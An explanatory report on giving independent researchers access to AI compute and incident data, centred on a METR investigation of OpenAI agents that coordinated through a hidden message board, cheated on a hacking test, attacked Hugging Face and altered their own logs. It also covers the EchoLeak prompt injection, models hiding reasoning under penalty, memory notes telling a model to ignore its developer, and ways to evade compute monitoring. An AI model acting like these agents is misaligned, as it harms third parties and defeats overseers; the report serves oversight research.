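# Sharing AI compute-monitoring and incident data with independent researchers

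## What AI oversight data are and how sharing them could do harm

AI oversight data are records that a regulator, an inspector or a company gathers to check how developers build AI systems or to learn from those systems' failures. The two main kinds are compute reports and incident reports. Compute reports describe which chips were used for an AI model, where and on what dates they ran, and how much training compute they delivered, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Incident reports describe events in which an AI system caused harm or broke limits its operators had set. Laws define incidents more narrowly, and they differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not.

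Governments have begun to collect AI oversight data, largely in confidence, but it is less settled who else may read them. An independent researcher, in the strict sense, is employed by neither the reporting company nor the overseer, chooses the research question, and may publish the answer. These researchers could find faults in the data and in the oversight itself. Publishing their findings could also make companies warier of reporting, or make the rules easier to evade.

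### A compute report and an incident report

The compute report below is fictitious, with round numbers.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and site | Company A, in a rented data centre in northern Sweden |
| Chips | 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May (90 days) |
| Average use of capacity | 40% |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

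The last entry is calculated from the ones above it. Ten thousand chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), perform roughly 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An overseer who can confirm the chips and the dates from another source, such as the data centre's power bills, can repeat the calculation and catch a false total. But a developer who claims 20% of capacity instead of 40% halves the total without changing any figure that an inspector can count, so the check depends on how well the overseer can estimate that percentage.

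Incident reports vary much more in what they contain. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, requires a reporting form with four items, which the legal-text site Counsel Stack reproduces: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's own internal use of the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for far more, because four lines cannot show why an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools) went wrong. A record along their lines might look like this, again with fictitious content:

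| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| What the system did | A coding agent with instructions to free disk space deleted a customer's backups |
| Log | The transcript of the run: prompts, commands, tool responses and the agent's written reasoning |
| Versions and tools | Exact model version, system prompt, list of tools and permissions |
| Cause | The agent misread a folder name; the operator had given it write access that the task did not need |
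| Remedy | Read-only access by default; a human confirms every deletion |

Ezell and colleagues would class the misread folder as a cognitive error, their term for a visible flaw in how an agent handles a task, which doesn't imply a human-like mind. The unnecessary write access is a contextual factor. If training had rewarded the agent for clearing space quickly, that would be a system factor. An investigator can find the misreading in the transcript and the excess access in a list of permissions, but needs the developer's internal documentation to check whether training played a part.

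The company that built or ran the system holds nearly all of this information first, then shares some of it with others. In California, developers report critical safety incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The US non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can report incidents in confidence, as Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes. The data centre's owner also keeps its own records of computing, which may differ from the developer's.

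Outside researchers get little of this data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists records that only company staff can see: users' interaction logs, safety incident reports, the data behind fine-tuning, and internal test results. With such records, researchers could calculate failure rates, which require a count of all uses as well as failures. Twenty deleted backups are much more alarming in a thousand sessions than in ten million. Researchers could also trace causes that recur across companies, test whether a safeguard reduced repeat failures after a company installed it, and check the overseer's own methods, including the 40% estimate.

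### Four ways that sharing can damage oversight

Companies may report less, or in blander words, if they expect outsiders to read the result. The closest evidence comes from other fields. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on aviation accident records, cites interviews with pilots operating in Greece that identified fear of blame, stigma and career damage as reasons for staying silent. Pressure to disclose can also produce more text that is less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011, companies began to list cyber risks whatever their actual exposure, and the link between the risks they listed and the breaches they later suffered weakened.

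Neither example involves researchers reading confidential records under contract, so we can only guess how far the effect carries over. Overseers still plan for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some adverse-event systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage filing. The European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal. A safe harbour goes further by protecting those who report or share information from some legal consequences. Strauss and colleagues think outside access to deployment data will probably require one, since logs can expose a company to lawsuits.

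Sharing can also teach violators what the overseer is able to detect. If a researcher shows that inspectors notice undeclared training runs only when a single site draws more than a certain amount of power, a developer who reads the paper can split the next run across three sites. AI models can also learn to evade monitoring. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating in their written reasoning. Strong penalties could lead the models to hide the misbehaviour, which made it harder to detect. The risk from publishing a study of an overseer's blind spots depends largely on whether the overseer can fix them first. When security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give up confidential data (a flaw known as EchoLeak), they told Microsoft, which fixed it. Some gaps in inspection,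 however, will take years to close, if they can be closed at all.

Shared data can also leak. A rival who obtained the sample compute report would learn roughly when Company A's next model is due and what it cost to train. A full record of EchoLeak would contain the text of the working attack. Agent transcripts contain users' prompts, including names, medical questions and passwords. The standard protection is de-identification, the removal of names and details that show who filed a report or whom it concerns. It can be defeated by re-identification, in which someone combines the stripped record with other information to work out who is behind it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had been pseudonymised or aggregated. Compute reports are especially hard to de-identify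 because very few companies can run tens of thousands of chips for three months. A report that gives the number of chips and the season may therefore identify the company that filed it, even with every name removed.

Finally, early publication can disrupt enforcement or litigation. For example, three months into a regulator's inquiry into a chatbot, a researcher with access to the same logs could publish a paper showing that the safety filter was off for a week in June. The company's lawyers would then know what evidence the regulator has, and witnesses could fit their accounts to the paper. If the paper contained a mistake, the defence would focus on it in court. Delaying publication would reduce these risks, but court cases can run for years, and a delay without an end date amounts to a ban on publishing.

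### What sharing can add

Sharing these data also has three potential benefits, the first of which is that outsiders find errors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit that publicly reported how much worse some companies' AI systems performed for some groups of people than for others. The providers then narrowed the gaps. They also cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Both cases involved publicity, which is less targeted than research access, but in each case improvements followed outside scrutiny.

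Sharing data can also improve oversight methods. Sidhu and colleagues report an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had raised 38.3% of the incidents. An overseer who relied only on automated alarms would miss more than a third of the incidents, and could learn this only from someone who had compared the two channels. The same figure is useful to anyone trying to evade the alarms. The most valuable findings about an overseer's methods are often the riskiest to publish, so it matters a great deal when they are published and who reads them first.

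Findings are also more credible when someone with no stake in them has checked them. Strauss and colleagues argue that the people best placed to watch a deployed system have economic and reputational reasons to play down what they see, and that outsiders can hardly verify any safety claim without data. Independence is a matter of degree, though. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, discloses that its authors' employer sells security products for agents, and that a correction process independent of the employer was still only planned when they closed the data set.

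### Five levels of access

Several arrangements fall between secrecy and full publication, and they differ in how much detail the researcher sees. The deleted backups from the sample incident report can illustrate these differences.

1. **Published totals.** The overseer practises aggregation: it publishes sums or averages in place of individual records. The backups become one unit in a line such as "data loss: 14 incidents". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date for an annual report to the legislature on critical safety incidents.
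2. **De-identified records.** Researchers receive the incident report itself, without the names of company and customer and with "spring" in place of the date. They can now read about the misread folder and compare it with other cases.
3. **Queries that the holder answers.** A researcher asks in how many deletions the agent had more access than its task needed. The holder runs the count on the full records and returns a number. No record leaves the building, but the researcher has to trust the count, and will not stumble on anything that the question did not anticipate.
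4. **A secure research environment.** The researcher reads the full transcripts in a controlled room or on a locked computer system, takes nothing away, and gets results out only after staff have checked them for confidential details.
5. **Work on the holder's premises under publication review.** The researcher sits with the engineers, sees systems as well as records, and can ask why the agent had write access at all. In return the holder may read the study before publication and remove confidential material.

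As the data become more detailed, usually fewer researchers get access and the holder has more influence over the outcome. At the fifth level, much depends on the wording of the agreement. A right to remove a password or a chip layout doesn't affect the conclusions. But Strauss and colleagues describe typical partnerships between AI companies and academics in which the company must approve publication. A researcher subject to that veto no longer meets the definition of an independent researcher.

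Auditors and investigators often see as much data as independent researchers, and sometimes more. An auditor checks a company against a standard that someone else wrote, such as whether it filed its reports by the legal deadline. An investigator reconstructs one event, as outsiders did inside OpenAI after its agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Both have a fixed brief, so they may not be free to pursue a different question when they find something unexpected in the data. Their client or the law also decides how much the public learns.

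### What outsiders have now

Most independent research on AI incidents relies on three public databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harm and near harm; anyone can submit a report, and editors review the submissions. The AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works similarly but also includes controversies, such as those over training data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is mostly automated and groups news articles about the same event. After removing duplicates and reports without actual harm, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents across the three databases between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor.

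All three depend heavily on the press. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the two submission-based databases as they stood in May 2024, when the AIID held 657 incidents and AIAAIC 905. Four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents. The *Guardian* was the largest source of its reports, and the other leading sources were also American or British outlets. The two databases had only six data fields in common, which makes them awkward to merge.

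An event enters an incident database only if someone recognises the harm as an AI failure and someone then reports it, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral easily meets both conditions. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes: no single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Slow harms are also easily missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Even reported incidents can take days to months to appear in the databases, according to *Scheming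 in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems deceiving their users or operators.

Trends in these counts are therefore easy to misread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects on the number of reports in the AIID. Public attention to AI raises it, while routine failures lower it because they stop being news. Its authors suspect that the second effect is much stronger. In a parallel to the first, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* reports that news coverage per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer. *The Agent Incident Registry* also warns against treating its records as failure rates. Calculating a rate requires the number of uses, which nobody outside the companies has.

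The causes of incidents are even harder to determine than their rates. Ezell and colleagues point out that public advisories on EchoLeak describe the attack but omit the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the design of the defences. Outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden instructions as hostile or recognised them and followed them anyway, so they cannot judge whether the fix was adequate.

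Company filings with the SEC might fill part of the gap, since US-listed companies must tell investors about risks and events that matter to the business. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. Using a method fixed in advance, they looked for a US-listed company behind each of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet (86) and Meta (81) accounting for more than half. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention.

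Companies described four of the 307 incidents as identifiable events in their filings. For three more, they mentioned only a related lawsuit or investigation. Together, these seven make up 2.3% of the incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 4.6%. For 278 incidents, the companies wrote only general language about the type of technology or harm, and that language fit both in just 84 cases. They wrote nothing related to the remaining 22. Most of the disclosed events had cost the company money or become legal matters. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million from winding down its algorithmic house-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment at its Cruise robotaxi unit.

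The figure holds up well to the researchers' own checks. They read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the "undisclosed" incidents and found no missed mention, though the miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. A second coder, working independently on a sample, disagreed with the first on all three lawsuit-only cases, so the true count could be five. The study covers only incidents that had already reached the press, so it cannot give a rate for corporate AI failures in general. It also leaves out press releases, earnings calls and company websites, where a company may well have acknowledged an incident. It does not show that anyone broke the law, because filings exist to inform investors, and many of these incidents may have been too small to matter to them.

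A preprint by Allmendinger and colleagues reached a compatible result with a larger sample of 1,901 incidents from all three databases. They used a looser test, whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk at all. For half of the incidents, the filings did not mention it either before or after the event. The two studies nearly agree on the share of incidents that companies themselves reported, which was 33 of the 1,901 (1.7%) in the preprint. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both samples draw on the AIID and are dominated by the same few large companies. Both also exclude privately held companies, including OpenAI, to which Allmendinger and colleagues trace more incidents than to any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

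## Outside researchers inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Company filings and press reports show little of what happens inside OpenAI, but in the summer of 2026 the company let three outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts of its agents misbehaving. They worked on OpenAI's premises under publication review, the most detailed level of access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives their findings and the terms they accepted. METR is a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do without human help and whether they could cause a catastrophe.

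The incident began in the second week of July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages that they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face's servers, and the company cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according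 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Who came in, and on what terms

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who was on contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. The plan was for two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there over three visits.

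The agreement listed seven questions. Three covered basic facts: which models took part, what instructions they had, and what they did in what order. Three more concerned the agents' reasoning, collaboration and any attempts at concealment. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The other six resemble questions from a general plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI also set the start and end dates of the period to be investigated. It told the researchers that a model had first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the researchers' brief.

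The researchers received two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The researchers pieced these entries together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The three outside researchers also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. The outside researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for anything else they wanted.

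The outside researchers also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access to it. The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. Three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read and summarise them, then spot-checked the results. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. It also switched off safety filters that had initially interfered with work on hacking records. Without OpenAI's goodwill, outside researchers would have had to pay for the model use themselves or read far less.

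### What they learned about the attack

Before the investigation began, The Decoder, following OpenAI's first account, wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR judged instead that they were mainly looking for clues about how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the code that counts as proof of success for any task in the set. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by the wrong route. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night.

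Better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the grading, but removing the impossible tasks might do more.

In the transcripts, some agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. Most joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly. The researchers searched every transcript for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

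Outsiders could not have established any of this from press reports or Hugging Face's logs. An intrusion log records what an attacker did on the victim's servers, but not the attacker's reasoning or earlier discussions with other agents.

### What OpenAI could take out of the report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of the work in general outline. It could remove any other non-public information from their report. Since almost everything the researchers saw was non-public, this right covered most of the report.

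OpenAI's most visible cuts to the public report were to the agents' written reasoning. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The authors paraphrased others, using curly brackets to mark a paraphrase and angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. They left out at least one excerpt because they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it. Many of the excerpts are terse and full of the agents' own jargon, so a reader who wants to dispute an interpretation needs the original words.

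OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model, some figures on the length of the transcripts, and parts of the method. The researchers calculated that 7.5% of the agents' activity had dropped out of the transcripts when the agents' working environments reset. They considered this too high and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons for thinking it too high, so readers cannot check the lower figure.

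To deal with this problem, the authors put a redaction statement on the first page, which says that apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Whenever OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. If they had failed to agree on wording for an important cut, the authors would have used the statement to disclose that. OpenAI could therefore remove a finding, but it would have had difficulty hiding the removal. A redaction statement is easy to add, and any data holder with a right of publication review could accept one.

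The statement relies only on the authors' judgment of what is important, which they measure against their own conclusions, and those had to stay within the seven questions. It would not cover a removed detail that pointed to an eighth question. It also leaves out other kinds of changes. OpenAI commented on drafts in four rounds, and in response the authors corrected errors and edited the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers cannot compare the versions. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, partly informed by the outside researchers' work, but they did not see it beforehand.

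### How more data changed the findings

The authors included a timeline of their drafts, which is unusually useful for judging what limited access would have cost.

| Visit | Records available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so, with more time | The main kinds of message and the agents' reasoning about ethical limits; still unclear how sophisticated the coordination was |
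| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The order of events, the large joint projects, and the discovery that agents had altered some records |

On the first two visits, the researchers did not know how much was missing from the 285 transcripts OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such a search finds agents that took part in the break-in but can easily miss agents that supplied ideas or assigned the work.

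The outside researchers therefore tested how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and concluded that the transcripts the researchers had been using to explain the attack covered only roughly 30% of the activity.

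For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board, similar to a search METR had proposed. When the researchers repeated their test, this time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely writer of six more. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since 99 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, METR estimates that it could read a little over 90% of the activity.

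The larger set allowed the researchers to correct some basic misunderstandings. PHASEONE appeared throughout the message board, and they had taken it for a stage in one of the joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They also found the altered records on that visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

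The researchers nearly published the weaker report. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but said they were willing to publish with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this option, saying that assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. Outsiders have a stronger case for more data when they can measure a gap than when they only suspect one, and OpenAI collected a fuller set only after the second draft had quantified what was missing.

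### Records that the agents had altered

Some of the transcripts were inaccurate because the agents had altered entries in about 7% of them. The alterations the researchers found were all small tests and easy to recognise. Some agents had tried to rewrite earlier parts of their own records, but the researchers found no case in which one had succeeded. They could not rule out having missed more skilful alterations, which would be harder to detect. According to the agents' reasoning, the aim was to mislead the automated scorer, not people.

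Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. In the transcripts they had, the researchers saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed. They thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy and could not check.

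A transcript can show what went wrong, as in the example of the deleted backups, only if the agent could not change it. Companies therefore need to keep logs where their agents cannot reach them, and overseers need a second record to compare with the first. In this case the second record was the message board. The researchers could detect gaps in either record by matching messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. A regulator who receives only a company's written summary cannot make this comparison.

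Some checks required very little from OpenAI. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock, for instance by asking its computer for the date. To test this method, they hid each known time in turn and predicted it from the others. The typical error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Because clock readings tend to cluster, this test overstated the method's accuracy. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, half of which lay between clock readings, and found that their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Sharing 20 timestamps reveals almost nothing about a company's models, but it helped validate a timeline of the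 whole attack.

The AI system that read the logs also made errors. The researchers used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysts, but some of the attacking agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Using a model from another developer would at least have avoided having a model analyze copies of itself. One transcript showed an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The first analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Other analysts overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies, but they were not confident that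 they would have noticed them. They warned that their anecdotes might make the agents look more innocent or better coordinated than they were.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI did not employ the three researchers. They had a large part in choosing the questions, but OpenAI set the dates and could remove material before they published. By a strict definition, they were investigators with a fixed brief rather than independent researchers.

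The agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the brief did not let the researchers investigate that. They also could not look into the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or ask whether the agents had used the July board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. The brief also omitted three topics from METR's own general plan: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. A regulator deciding whether it was safe for OpenAI to continue would probably have started with the topics the brief left out.

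Part of METR's answer, The Decoder reports, is that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while narrower ones can give the public basic facts sooner. The report came out 44 days after the attack ended, and it lists its exclusions, so nobody need mistake it for a full inquiry. This is a fair defence of a first report. But the agreement did not provide for a second one, and an investigation that stops at the basic facts leaves the company as the only source on the causes.

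The objection about control is harder to answer. OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation, which records the outsiders saw, and how long they could stay. It also supplied the models that did most of the reading, and it could decline to invite anyone next time. METR concedes in a footnote that the authors knew a damaging report might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The authors add that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they stand by their substantive claims.

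They deserve credit for disclosing this. The wording is probably gentler than it would have been without such worries, so readers have more reason to trust the counts and the sequence of events than the tone. The published text doesn't show which judgment calls they had in mind.

OpenAI's conduct during the investigation is evidence against the suspicion that it was merely for show. The company gave the researchers transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. It also repeated their completeness test and confirmed the embarrassing result. The additional data made the report longer and more alarming, since without them the altered records might never have been discovered. But OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. Another company, or OpenAI under different management, could have stopped after the first two days. Investigators with legal powers like those of air accident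 authorities would not need an invitation.

### The access that a full investigation would need

Three months earlier, METR had tried a broader arrangement. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it work with their most capable internal models and gave it extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments or gained privileges they should not have had, and others fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks.

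The two projects complement each other. The May report showed that such behaviour was not limited to one developer, which an investigation inside a single company cannot do. But the report could not follow one event through 1,300 transcripts, and its count of 44 incidents does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

METR has also listed the access outsiders would need to find the causes of a serious incident. The table compares that list with the access OpenAI provided in July and August.

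| Access that METR asks for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts with a little over 90% of the message-board activity; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
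| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, retraining with parts of the data removed to see what changes | None |

OpenAI came close on transcripts and interviews, which are enough to reconstruct what happened, but it provided almost nothing that would help explain why. The three researchers were told that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed requests from strangers on a message board. The researchers could have tested this idea with access to the training data, but without it they could only mention the idea and note that it was out of scope.

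The missing items are also the most sensitive for a company. Training data and methods are among its most valuable secrets, and OpenAI was already removing hints about them from a report that did not deal with training. Sharing a working copy of the internal model would have carried its own risk, because hundreds of copies had just taken part in a real attack. A secure research environment would reduce both risks if it were isolated more reliably than the original test. Repeatedly retraining a leading model on different data would still cost far more than $400,000, so in practice outsiders would have to run such experiments on smaller models or ask the company to run them.

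### Incidents that OpenAI publishes itself

The next disclosure came from researchers with no access to OpenAI. On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how four researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public.

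The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks and had kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as a case of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), whereas it had handled Hugging Face as a conventional security incident. So the initial label affected how the company dealt with the event. The wiki researchers needed no permission to publish, and OpenAI could not edit their draft, but their method works only when agents leave traces on a public website.

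On 16 September OpenAI introduced a system for publishing such cases. Any employee can flag one, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it has finished investigating, but security, legal obligations and the need to warn affected parties can delay the details. An employee whose request to publish is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

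OpenAI's criteria for publishing incidents cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to deployment. An incident need not have caused harm or belong to a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI intends to publish even when it is unsure whether a case matters, and it accepts that some will turn out to be isolated oddities. It admitted that its earlier reporting had been less systematic and less frequent than it should have been, the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reported.

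The short deadlines, however, apply to the simpler cases. An attack on another company's servers would almost certainly go into the slow track.

OpenAI published six incidents along with the new rules. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into the summaries it used as memory, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for exposed access keys and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Models had also used OpenAI's internal package store as a message board during training. This was close to one of the subjects that OpenAI had kept out of the August investigation, and no outsider checked the company's account of it. The oldest case dated from October 2025, when a model without a source to cite uploaded a file to the public internet and cited that. OpenAI took eleven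 months to disclose it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

These six accounts are more useful to researchers as leads than as data. OpenAI chose the cases and wrote the summaries, and it cautioned that they do not show how often the behaviour occurs. Researchers who doubt a summary cannot ask for the transcript. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, has argued that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine. The six reports fall well short of that standard. They would come closer if OpenAI let outsiders read the records behind a random selection of the cases it published and those it decided not to publish.

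OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. For now, OpenAI can change both the deadlines and the criteria at its own discretion.

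## Confidential incident reports under US state and federal schemes

OpenAI can change its own disclosure rules, but not California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires developers of the largest AI models to report their most serious failures to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and it keeps those reports confidential. Outsiders can expect to read only an annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027. Cal OES will have to make the summary useful without identifying any of the handful of companies it covers.

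### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Company A's fictitious run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ would have been too small by a factor of about three. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

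1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its output), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

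A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, nor would a cyberattack of any size that a person had directed.

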